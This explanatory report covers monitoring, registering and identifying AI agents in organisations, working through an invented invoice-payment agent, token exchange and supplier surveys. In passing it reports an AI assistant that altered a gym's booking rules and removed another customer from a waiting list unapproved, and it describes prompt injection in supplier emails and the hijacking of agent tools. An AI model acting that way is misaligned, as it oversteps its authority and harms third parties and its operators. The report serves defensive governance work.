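# Monitoring and accountability for AI agents inside organisations

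## What an AI agent in an organisation is and what must be known about it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with little human involvement between the steps. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, screen job applications and write software. Agents read files, send messages, change records and make payments, often through accounts that administrators created for people or for ordinary programs. Monitoring means finding out which agents operate in an organisation's systems and what they do there. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an agent's actions and answer for the consequences.

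*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), used a stricter measure in its survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the responding organisations already had agents calling APIs in live systems, according to the Control Institute's November 2026 guide, *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*.

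### What makes a system an agent

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five traits of AI agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order. It calls outside tools, such as databases, web browsers or email. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. Its actions change something outside itself, such as a bank balance or a customer record. It adjusts its plan to the results, perhaps by retrying or by passing the matter to a person. Each request an agent sends to other software is a tool call. Tool calls distinguish an agent from a bare language model, the text-producing AI at the core of most agents.

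Other sources define agents differently. The OECD article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own and handle a range of tasks, which would exclude an agent that only handles invoices. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not define agents. Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture and every agent meets its definition of an AI system.

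For an organisation that wants to know who changed its records, the range of things an AI system can do matters less than whether it can make changes without a person approving each one. Even a small task can go wrong when a system works this way. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant modified the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

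### One invoice, from email to payment

In an invented company with 2,000 staff, the personnel department uses a recruitment agent that ranks job applicants. The accounts department uses an invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to an order, has a second agent check the bank details, and pays amounts up to €5,000 without further approval. The accounts department set up the invoice agent with the login of one of its clerks because that login already worked in every system the task involved.

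One morning a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €3,480. The arrival of the email starts the agent, and these tool calls follow:

| Step | Tool call | Name in that system's own record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail system: open the email and the attached PDF | The clerk |
| 2 | Purchasing system: look up the order number on the invoice (mistyped, so no result) | The clerk |
| 3 | Purchasing system: search by supplier and amount (one order found) | The clerk |
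| 4 | Bank-details agent: request a check of the account number | None |
| 5 | Supplier database, called by the bank-details agent: read the account number on file (it matches) | An account that several programs share |
| 6 | Payment system: pay €3,480 | The clerk |
| 7 | Ledger: mark the invoice as paid | The clerk |
| 8 | Mail system: send the supplier a confirmation | The clerk |

A chatbot given the same PDF would summarise it for an employee, who would then look up the order and make the payment, and the payment record would correctly name that employee. A fixed script could pay the invoice unaided, but only by following steps a programmer had written. When it found no order under that number at step 2, it would stop or put the invoice in a queue, as it would with every other mistyped invoice. Nobody wrote the agent's step 3, a second search that the language model produced in response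 to the empty result. The search was sensible this time, but it could have turned up a different order for the same sum.

Human involvement can vary widely within one product. Staufer and colleagues found that on many business platforms, people are closely involved while configuring an agent, when they choose its triggers and limits. Once the agent is in service, a new email or a database change may start it running with nobody involved.

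### Why ordinary records fall short

Suppose the supplier rings a week later to say that the money never arrived. The company then needs answers to five questions:

- Which agents are at work in its systems?
- For whom does each one act?
- What can each one reach?
- What did each one do?
- Who answers for the result?

The payment system holds a time, an amount, an account number and the name of the clerk, who was on holiday. The entry would look the same whether the clerk, the agent or an intruder with a stolen login had paid the invoice. Sharing credentials like this is common. The Control Institute reports that, in the Postman survey, about three in ten organisations with agents in live use let them share credentials with other software.

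Re-running the agent will not reliably show what it did either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Language models choose their output partly at random, and the rest of the model's input and the state of the systems it consults may also change between runs. Given the same mistyped invoice on Thursday, the agent might pass it to a person, so only a record made on Monday can show what it did that day.

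If the money went to a fraudster, the invoice agent may have sent the bank-details agent the wrong supplier name in the handover at step 4. Or the bank-details agent may have correctly compared the number with a database entry that someone had already altered. The fault might also lie with whoever decided that a match was enough to release the money. The guidance describes this kind of case, in which several agents approve a payment, each within a limited scope, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The company's payment system recorded step 6 but none of the earlier steps.

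### Identification, authentication, authorisation and logging

Security staff have long used four basic controls for people and ordinary software. A draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply them to AI agents.

Identification establishes which actor made a request, such as the invoice agent rather than the clerk. Authentication proves that identity with a password, a secret key or a digital certificate. Authorisation determines what the actor may do, such as read orders but not salaries. Logging records what the actor did.

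The borrowed login gets past these controls undetected. The clerk's password is valid, so authentication succeeds. The clerk is allowed to make payments, so authorisation also succeeds, and the payment system records the payment as usual. The only error is in the identification, and every later record repeats it.

The login also weakens the spending limit. If the clerk may pay up to €20,000, the payment system will enforce that limit, and the agent's own €5,000 limit exists only in its instructions. A supplier's email could contain hidden instructions to ignore the €5,000 limit, an attack known as prompt injection. Under least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, the payment system itself would enforce the €5,000 limit. Booth and colleagues leave open how to apply the rule when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. They also want each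 agent linked to the person it acts for, and systems can carry that link in a short-lived digital pass.

The invoice agent could still be misused if it had its own identity. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad rights to change contracts and approve payments. The actions are logged under the right agent's identity and the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

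### Provider and deployer

Technical records can show which agent acted, but the law determines which organisation answers to a regulator. The AI Act divides this responsibility between two main roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Each role has separate duties, which are strictest for high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants.

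The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these definitions to practical cases. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission takes authority to mean responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. If the invented company bought its recruitment agent from a software vendor that also runs it, the vendor is the provider and the company is still the deployer. If the company's own engineers built the invoice agent for internal use under the company's name, the company is both provider and deployer. The clerk is neither, because employees who act under their employer's instructions and control do not count as separate deployers.

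Most agents involve a further party, the developer of the underlying model. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another firm's general-purpose model, regulation applies to both the model and the agent, and the model's developer has its own obligations. None of these roles identifies a person inside the company, so the company must appoint an owner, the named person or team responsible for an agent's purpose, access and retirement.

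### The framework of 2024

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early framework for most of these questions. It defines "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how, and it includes agents that an organisation builds only for itself. The paper uses "deployer" differently from the AI Act, to mean the firm that runs an agent and serves it to users, which is often the AI developer. It assesses three kinds of measure.

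An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and can also identify which one. Designers must choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it and how specific it is. For the €3,480 payment, it could be a line of data in the request to the payment system, visible to the company and perhaps to the bank. It could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's goal, tools, permissions, developer and user. Chan and colleagues saw identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks, which can mark text, images or audio but not a bank transfer.

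Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, so that someone can block or pause them. It suits clear rules, such as a forbidden tool or a spending cap, and does not require storing the data. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that hires people for their long-term contribution to a company. Bias in its choices might show only after many decisions over a long time, so the company may have to keep the logs after it stops using the agent. The invented company's recruitment agent has the same problem, because its rankings could be biased even if no single one looks wrong.

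Agents are easier to track than employees in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build agents to automatically record their own activity in detail, although their speed and scale make traditional monitoring ineffective.

Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption, and privacy was one of their two main reasons for caution. When an agent does a person's work, information about the agent may also be information about the person. An employer with full logs of an employee's assistant has close to a full record of that employee's day. They proposed that data collection should match the risk of the activity, and that each reader of the logs should see only the records and detail needed for a legitimate purpose.

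The other was concentration of power. Banks and websites could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from an approved firm. That would spread identifiers quickly, but it would also push users towards a few approved firms, regardless of how those firms keep logs or how well their agents fit the users' needs. Chan and colleagues suggested avoiding this through voluntary standards and free, open-source identifiers, with requirements only for high-risk tools. Inside a single company, the privacy objection matters more than the one about concentration, because the company already decides what may connect to its systems. Concentration is still a concern when the company's agents deal with outside services.

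### What has come into use

Product makers had documented little of this by the end of 2025. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its web requests so that receiving sites could verify their origin. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Ten gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, did not test the products, and left out agents that companies build for internal use. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what buyers can learn from vendors than of practice inside organisations.

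Official advice has moved closer to the 2024 proposals. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for the government of New South Wales, says each agent should have a named owner and audit logs, and ideally a unique identity. The joint guidance of May 2026 goes further, recommending a cryptographic identity for every agent and a trusted registry, with access denied to any agent not listed in it. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and it is unclear whether paying suppliers or ranking applicants qualifies.

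Detailed technical instructions are still being prepared. NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The agency plans a project to demonstrate working methods. Many organisations have gone ahead without the instructions, and about four in ten in the Postman survey had not worked out at all how credentials and identity should work for agents.

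## Finding and registering the agents at work

A company can appoint an owner for an agent only if it knows the agent exists. In the invented company, the accounts department did not tell the security team about the invoice agent, and the agent works through a clerk's login, so no new account appeared. Security staff call such agents shadow AI, after shadow IT, the older name for software that employees use without the IT department's approval. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), shadow agents run on laptops, do not identify themselves, and are often built by the person who uses them. To find them, a company has to combine traces from several systems.

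### Where agents leave traces

**Application permissions.** When an employee connects an AI tool to a company mailbox or customer database, a consent screen usually appears. Clicking "Allow" creates an OAuth grant, a standing permission for the tool to act through the employee's account. A list of grants shows each tool's name, the employee and what the tool can access. Okta sells identity software, and its documentation, *AI agent discovery*, describes a browser extension that records these grants as employees make them. The extension works only in browsers the company manages, so it misses grants made on a private laptop, although the system that issued them may still list them. The invoice agent has no grant because it signs in with the clerk's password.

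**Model usage bills.** Companies that build their own agents usually pay a model developer by the amount of text processed, and the bill can break this down by access key or project. In the invented company, the security team finds the invoice agent because a key belonging to the accounts department runs up charges every day, including Sundays, when nobody is in the office. These bills don't cover agents whose model use is included in a software subscription, agents that employees pay for themselves, or agents that use a freely downloadable model on the company's own machines. Several agents may also share one key.

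**Network and gateway logs.** Network logs show which computers connect to model developers' servers. They rarely show whether a person was chatting or an agent was working, and they miss agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud. A gateway is a checkpoint through which a company routes its model requests or tool calls. It can record which program sent each one, but it misses programs that bypass it. Companies can automatically compare the systems they detect with those in the register. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly checks the sources of AI activity records against the list of known systems. When it finds an unknown source, it creates an entry pending review and assigns an administrator to register it. It also records every search, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can check that the searches were done.

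**Software on staff computers.** Security programs on laptops can find agents installed there, but coverage is recent and uneven. The version Microsoft (2026) announced in May covered Windows devices and one agent, the personal assistant OpenClaw. The coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code were to follow. Okta's version depended on another firm's security product, CrowdStrike Falcon. A scan that looks for known products will probably miss a script an employee wrote. Speakeasy, which also sells agent discovery software, notes that a scan can show that an agent is installed, but not which identity it uses or whether anyone approved it.

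**Tool-server configurations.** Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that 20 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index support. An agent's configuration file lists the MCP servers it can call, each of which gives access to a resource such as a database or a mailbox. These files show which servers an agent can use, but not whether it has used them. Agents that call other software directly don't have this file.

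**Purchasing records.** Invoices and card statements show paid subscriptions and usually name the buyer, who can often say who is responsible for the agent. They don't show free tools or agents that a supplier adds to a product the company has already bought.

Staff can build agents in software the company already has, such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio, without buying or installing anything. A company that connects these platforms to Okta's product can collect each agent's owner, status and permissions. But each supplier's own console covers only that supplier's customers and products. For example, Speakeasy notes that the ChatGPT Enterprise console and the Microsoft Copilot dashboard don't show each other's users. Someone at the company has to combine the lists and remove the duplicates.

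CloudEagle, another software vendor, points out that sign-in logs, browser data, card spending and consent grants all record human actions. They may therefore show no new entry when an incoming email starts an agent that an employee built on an existing platform. Model bills and gateway logs do not have this weakness, because they record the agent's own activity.

### Estimating how many remain unseen

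Suppose a scan of staff computers finds 60 agents and the network logs reveal 50, with 30 appearing in both. The company then knows of 80 agents (60 + 50 − 30). Biologists estimate animal populations from two such counts, a method called capture-recapture, and the same arithmetic works here. The logs caught 30 of the 60 agents in the scan, or half. If they also caught half of all the agents in the company, then 50 is half of the total:

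60 × 50 / 30 = 100

About 20 agents would have escaped both searches.

The estimate assumes that an agent in the scan is no more likely than any other agent to appear in the logs. In practice, both searches easily recognise well-known products and tend to miss agents that staff wrote themselves. The easy cases then make up most of the overlap, the logs seem more thorough than they are, and the estimate comes out too low. Sorting the same 80 agents into two groups shows how large the error can be:

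| | Scan | Logs | Both | Known | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known products | 40 | 35 | 28 | 47 | 50 |
| Agents written by staff | 20 | 15 | 2 | 33 | 150 |
| Together | 60 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 200 |

The estimate has doubled, and staff wrote most of the missing agents. The figure of 150 is shaky because it depends on an overlap of only two agents, and an overlap of three would reduce it to 100. It is better evidence of where to search next than of how many agents exist. Both estimates leave out agents that neither search could ever find, such as those in a supplier's cloud.

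The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers only laptops and the other only cloud platforms, few agents will appear in both. The overlap will also be too small if an agent appears under a different name in each search and nobody matches the two names.

### Agents that arrive from outside

Some of the agents in a company's systems belong to other people. A supplier's agent might log in to the invented company's supplier portal to check on an unpaid invoice, and an applicant's assistant might fill in a job application. The company's systems record these visits under the supplier's or applicant's account. The AI assistant that modified the Australian gym's booking system belonged to a customer.

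A business can recognise an outside agent reliably only if the agent's developer cooperates. Programs that visit websites normally send a line of text naming themselves, called a user-agent string. Any program can copy another's string, so a site also needs to know which internet addresses the genuine agent uses. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index published both stable strings and address ranges. Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake, but ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that used them.

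Some developers have reasons not to cooperate, since websites may block agents they recognise. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems meant to block automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching web pages for a user works just like a human assistant, so it need not follow the instructions websites publish for automated visitors.

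Unusual speed or activity at odd hours may suggest an agent, but a person using ordinary automation software can look much the same. A valid signature shows which product sent the request, but not whether the supplier authorised what the agent is doing. A business can offer suppliers a separate connection for their agents and require them by contract to use it. It should also apply its rules to every account. If the gym's system had refused all early bookings, it would have blocked the request whether it came from a person or an agent.

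### The register entry

The agent register is the organisation's list of its own agents. Microsoft's is unusually large. RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that the company had hundreds of thousands of agents by August 2026. Microsoft's software automatically collects each agent's owner, the platform it came from, where it is available, its intended users and its life-cycle stage. Staff still check the inventory and resolve discrepancies with the product teams. Other Microsoft guidance adds the agent's capabilities, data sources, custom actions and permissions to this list.

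A smaller company can start with a spreadsheet. After the discovery on the model bill, the entry for the invoice agent might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and number | Invoice agent, A-014 |
| Purpose | Match suppliers' invoices to orders and pay those that agree |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; deputy: finance systems manager |
| Builder and model | The company's own engineers; language model from an outside developer |
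| Where it runs and what starts it | Company cloud account; new email in the invoices mailbox |
| Identity | A clerk's login; separate account due by 31 January 2027 |
| Systems it uses | Mail, purchasing, payments, ledger |
| Other agents it calls | Bank-details agent, A-015 |
| What it can change | Payments, ledger entries, outgoing email |
| Limit | €5,000 per invoice, set in its instructions; the payment system does not enforce it |
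| Personal data | Names, contact details and some bank details of suppliers |
| Records | Separate logs in each system; no combined log |
| How found | Model usage bill, October 2026 |
| Status | Under review; a person approves every payment until the separate account exists |
| Next review | 31 January 2027, or before any change to tools, model or limit |

The entry is useful partly because it records faults. Listing the limit simply as "€5,000" would suggest a control that the payment system does not have. The bank-details agent needs its own entry because it has its own access and might serve other agents. Some agents also create temporary sub-agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see them. Listing each sub-agent would be impractical, so the parent's entry should record whether it can create them and what access they receive.

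### What suppliers disclose

For an agent the company has bought, such as its recruitment agent, some of these details have to come from the supplier. Published documents often lack them. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 products and found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Information on safety, evaluation and social impact was missing much more often, for 135 of 240 fields. The 13 products for business workflows had the largest share of these fields empty, at 69 of 104. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 products, and four products that could act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

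An empty field may mean that the supplier does the work without publishing it. Only 23% of the companies responded when the researchers asked for corrections, and only four products received substantive comments. A buyer can ask for the same information before signing a contract, when the supplier has more reason to answer. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the 2025 edition as a snapshot from 31 December 2025. Products may have changed since then, and the paper's publication in a conference's 2026 proceedings was not a new edition.

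### From approval to retirement

Ideally, an agent's future owner submits an application, and someone else checks the agent's purpose, access and limits before it starts work. The level of checking can depend on the risk. Microsoft lets its employees create and share simple, low-risk agents, while more complex agents that belong to teams need documentation for audits and for security and privacy checks. An agent found after it has started work, like the invoice agent, needs the same review, and someone must decide whether it may keep running during the review.

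Changing an agent after it has been approved can make the approval meaningless. An engineer could raise the invoice agent's limit to €10,000 by editing one line of its instructions. Adding a tool or switching to a different language model can matter just as much. The company should require new approval for such changes. It should also regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises.

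Agents usually lose their owners when people change jobs or leave. Microsoft's identity system uses "sponsor" for what this report calls the owner, the person accountable for an agent's purpose, and "owner" for the technical administrator. It requires every agent identity to have at least one sponsor, but that person may later leave. Semperis, a security company, says that if an administrator deletes the leaver's account, the agent appears in the system's count of unmanaged agents, but if the administrator only disables the account, the agent still seems to have a sponsor and is not counted. So besides checking that every agent has a named owner, the company needs to compare the names with its list of current staff and ask the remaining owners from time to time whether they still accept responsibility.

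A handover can be part of the procedure for staff who move or leave. Microsoft offers automated tasks that notify a departing sponsor's manager and co-sponsors, and transfer the agents to the manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these tasks the agents transfer silently, but the software company Simform says they transfer only if an administrator has set up the task and the system has a manager on record for the leaver. An administrator can check which is right with a test account. Either way, a manager who receives an agent automatically may know nothing about it, so the register should show the new owner only once that person has accepted.

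To retire an agent, a company must switch it off, revoke its keys and permissions, remove its triggers and tool connections, and keep its register entry and logs for later questions. The invoice agent is harder to retire because it uses a clerk's login. The company can revoke its access only by changing the clerk's password, which would also cut off any other program that uses that password. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, but team agents continue as long as someone periodically confirms responsibility for them. Long inactivity is also a useful sign that an agent may need retiring. Entra Diff, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists inactivity checks among Microsoft's newer policies for agents.

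### What the 2026 surveys measured

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, published several surveys on these problems in 2026. The first, *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), was an online survey of 383 IT and security professionals conducted in August and September 2025. More than 16% said their organisations did not track the creation of new AI-related identities. The press release, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), adds that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. A lack of clear ownership was among the most significant problems for 51%. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing such identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

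These figures are only partly about agents. When the survey asked what counts as an AI identity, most respondents chose service accounts (accounts for ordinary software), API keys or tokens, and chatbots, so an organisation with no AI agents could have been among the 78%.

A second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), covered agents directly and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January. Token Security, which sells agent discovery software, funded the survey and helped with the questions. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered an AI agent they did not know about, and 41% had done so more than once. These agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

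The survey's 82% is the share of enterprises that had discovered unknown agents, although the press release's headline says that they "have" them. It would include a company that had found and registered every agent, but not one that never looked. A company that searches thoroughly will discover more agents and has good reason to be confident that it can see them. The 82% therefore need not contradict the 68% who were highly confident that they could see their agents, although the alliance thinks it does.

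Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a third survey, of 228 professionals in January 2026, in which 67% of the organisations used agents to automate tasks and 52% used them to retrieve data or do research. The alliance's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), says that 68% could not clearly tell the activity of agents from that of people.

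Vendor funding can affect which questions a survey asks and which results reach the headline, though it does not make the answers false. Token Security benefits if companies worry about undiscovered agents, and Oasis benefits if they worry about unmanaged identities. If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 82% would be about four percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them. The surveys are good evidence that many security professionals have found unknown agents and lack procedures for retiring them, but they cannot establish what share of all companies is in this position or how many agents any one company has missed.

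## Giving each agent an identity and linking it to a person

The invoice agent's register entry sets 31 January 2027 as the deadline for a separate account. Before creating it, the company has to decide what the account will identify, and whether the payment record should also show the person the agent acts for. There are four common arrangements, and each would leave a different record of the €3,480 payment to the packaging supplier:

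| Arrangement | Name in the payment record | What the company could not prove from it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's login | The clerk | Whether the clerk, the agent or an intruder paid |
| A shared service account | "Finance automation" | Which of the programs using the account paid |
| The agent's own identity | Invoice agent, A-014 | On whose authority the agent paid |
| Its own identity plus a delegation | Invoice agent, A-014, for the head of accounts payable | Whether the head knew of this payment, or whether someone had misled the agent |

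An agent can end up with an employee's login without anyone handing over a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about weak identity practices, describes agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's own account and can do whatever the employee can. If such an agent makes a payment from a clerk's account, the company cannot show that the clerk did not make it, and a clerk who did commit fraud could blame the agent. The company lacks what security staff call non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something even if that person denies it.

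A service account belongs to software, so using one at least keeps the clerk's name off the payment. But the bank-details agent shares its service account with several programs, so, as with the clerk's password, the company cannot lock one out without cutting off the rest. A shared API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request, has the same weakness. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

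Once the invoice agent has its own identity, an investigator can look up A-014 in the register and find its owner. That is probably enough for an agent that does one job for one department, provided the register also keeps the names of past owners. But if twelve recruiters use the recruitment agent, the record would show that the agent opened an applicant's file, but not whose request led it to do so. The agent's account would also need access to every vacancy that any of the twelve handles. With a delegation, each request includes the recruiter's name, and the applicant database can check the recruiter's rights as well as the agent's.

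### How a running program proves what it is

An agent could sign in to its new account with a password, but the password would have to sit in a file that the agent can read, and anyone who copied the file could pose as the agent. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard that companies already use for ordinary software, removes the stored password. The system on which a program runs vouches for it instead. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose using it for agents. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

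1. An administrator registers a name for the agent within the company's domain, such as "finance/invoice-agent", and the conditions a program must meet to receive that name. The conditions might specify a cloud account and a software package.
2. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIFFE service on the same machine for a credential, without presenting a password.
3. The service gathers facts about the program from the operating system and the cloud platform, and compares them with the registered conditions.
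4. If they match, the service gives the agent a signed certificate that ties its name to a cryptographic key. The certificate expires soon, often within an hour.
5. The agent shows the certificate to the payment system and uses its private key to prove that the certificate is its own.
6. Before the certificate expires, the service repeats the check and issues a new one.

A thief who copies the certificate cannot use it without the private key. SPIFFE also offers a simpler credential that anyone who holds it, including a thief, can use until it expires.

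Kasselman and colleagues also require companies to keep all credentials away from the language model. The program around the model attaches them to tool calls. If the model could see a key, a prompt injection in a supplier's invoice might make it put the key in its reply.

The check in step 3 usually covers the software package and the place where it runs. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, this kind of identity authenticates "the container and not the content". If the invoice agent loads its instructions from a separate text file after it starts, an engineer could change the €5,000 limit in that file to €10,000, and the agent would still receive the same certificate. The company could add a digital fingerprint of the instructions to the registered conditions. Kasselman and colleagues allow for checks on configuration but do not require any particular one.

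### How a token names both the person and the agent

The certificate identifies the agent, and OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow" button on consent screens, can link the agent to a person. An authorisation server, usually part of the company's sign-in system, records the person's consent and issues access tokens. These are digital passes, usually short-lived, that show a system who is making a request and what they may do.

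In the invented company, the head of accounts payable signs in once, sees what access the invoice agent is requesting and approves it. After that, the agent can get new tokens when invoices arrive without ever learning the head's password. It proves its own identity to the authorisation server each time it requests a token.

At step 4 of the invoice run, the agent needs the bank-details agent to check an account number. The invoice agent should use token exchange, an OAuth extension published in 2020, rather than hand over the token it uses for payments. With that token, the bank-details agent could make payments too, and the payment system would record them under the invoice agent's name. In a token exchange, the invoice agent sends the authorisation server its own credential, a token that represents the head of accounts payable, and the name of the system it needs to call. If the company's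 rules allow the call, the server issues a new token that names both the head and the agent and is valid only at that system. The bank-details agent then makes its own exchange before it reads the supplier database.

Simplified, the tokens would contain the following, with the standard's field names in brackets:

| Field | Invoice agent's token for the payment system | Token it passes to the bank-details agent | Bank-details agent's token for the supplier database |
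|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for (sub) | Head of accounts payable | Head of accounts payable | Head of accounts payable |
| Current actor (act) | Invoice agent, A-014 | Invoice agent, A-014 | Bank-details agent, A-015 |
| Earlier actor (act, nested) | None | None | Invoice agent, A-014 |
| Valid only at (aud) | Payment system | Bank-details agent | Supplier database |
| Permission (scope) | Make payments | Request a check | Read account numbers |
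| Expires (exp) | 09:10 | 09:10 | 09:07 |

The supplier database previously recorded only a shared account. It could now record that A-015 read the account number at A-014's request, on the head's authority. Under the token exchange standard, a system deciding whether to allow a request may consider the person and the current actor, but not earlier actors, which are included only for information. Otsuka and colleagues say that permissions must narrow each time one agent delegates to another, as they do here. The standard leaves this narrowing to the authorisation server, so the company has to write the rule itself.

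The company also has to choose the right name for the first row. An email started the invoice agent, and nobody asked it to pay this supplier. If the company entered the name of the clerk who used to handle such invoices, the new record would be as false as the old one. The head's name would be accurate, but it would show only who approved the agent's work in general. The company could also let the agent act under its own identity, with no person in the token, and rely on the register to link the agent to a person.

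The company may want the head to approve each unusual payment. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation. The approval must go through the authorisation server, which could send a notification to the head's phone. NIST warns against asking too often, because people who receive constant requests learn to click "Allow" without reading them.

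### What counts as one agent

A company could give an identity to any of several things that people loosely call "the agent". Otsuka and colleagues separate the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running copy, and the authority delegated for a piece of work. The invoice agent and the recruitment agent might use the same language model, so an identity for the model would not distinguish them. At the end of the month, the company might run twenty copies of the invoice agent at once, and an identity for each copy would fill the register with entries that last a few minutes.

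The configured agent is the best unit for the register because it has a purpose, an owner and a limit. Each action record can then include a number for the running copy and another for the task, so that an investigator can tell which copy misread an invoice. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues left open whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. Lawyers, by contrast, count agents to decide who is liable.

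*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes identifiers that never change, never pass to another agent, and carry no meaning that a system could use to grant access. If the company renames the invoice agent "payables assistant", last year's records still match its identifier. When the company retires A-014, it gives the replacement a new number.

Changing an agent's language model or adding a tool is a harder case, because the agent may then behave differently under the same number. Issuing a new number for every change would mean setting up the agent's access again each time, and would split its history across many numbers. It is more practical to keep A-014, record the agent's version with every action, and issue a new number only when its purpose changes.

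### Issuing and revoking identities

A company can use its own identity service to issue credentials to the agents it builds. Issuing separate credentials to bought agents is harder, because a vendor's platform may host dozens of them for one customer, and the employee who creates an agent usually has no right to create accounts in the systems it will use. Carleton, who works at the AI company Anthropic, writes that in practice all these agents end up sharing one credential, so the systems they use cannot distinguish between them.

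Carleton proposes that the platform sign a short statement for each agent, giving its identifier and details such as its group and role. A customer's administrator tells each receiving system once to trust the platform's signature for that customer. The system then accepts new agents the first time they appear and grants access according to their group or role. This would show which agent did what, but a new agent could read company data before anyone has registered it. The platform can also copy its agents into the customer's own directory. Carleton makes this optional, but a company that wants a complete register should insist on it. The proposal is an early draft with many unwritten sections, and it does not represent Anthropic's position.

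Revoking an agent's identity does not take full effect immediately. The issuer stops issuing credentials, but those already issued work until they expire. In Carleton's example, the signed statement lasts five minutes. If the agent exchanges it just before it expires for an access token that lasts an hour, the agent could keep working for up to 65 minutes after being retired. An agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds could make 390 payments in that time.

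The payment system could close this gap by checking each token with the authorisation server before accepting it. This adds a short wait, which is worthwhile for payments. Systems can also subscribe to warnings that a token or account is no longer valid. Kasselman and colleagues require subscribers to act on these warnings without undue delay but leave subscribing optional.

### When the person leaves

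Suppose the head of accounts payable resigns. If the agent used the head's login, an administrator would have to either disable the account, which would stop the agent, or keep a former employee's account open. An agent that acts only under its own identity would keep running, but nobody would be responsible for it until someone updated the register.

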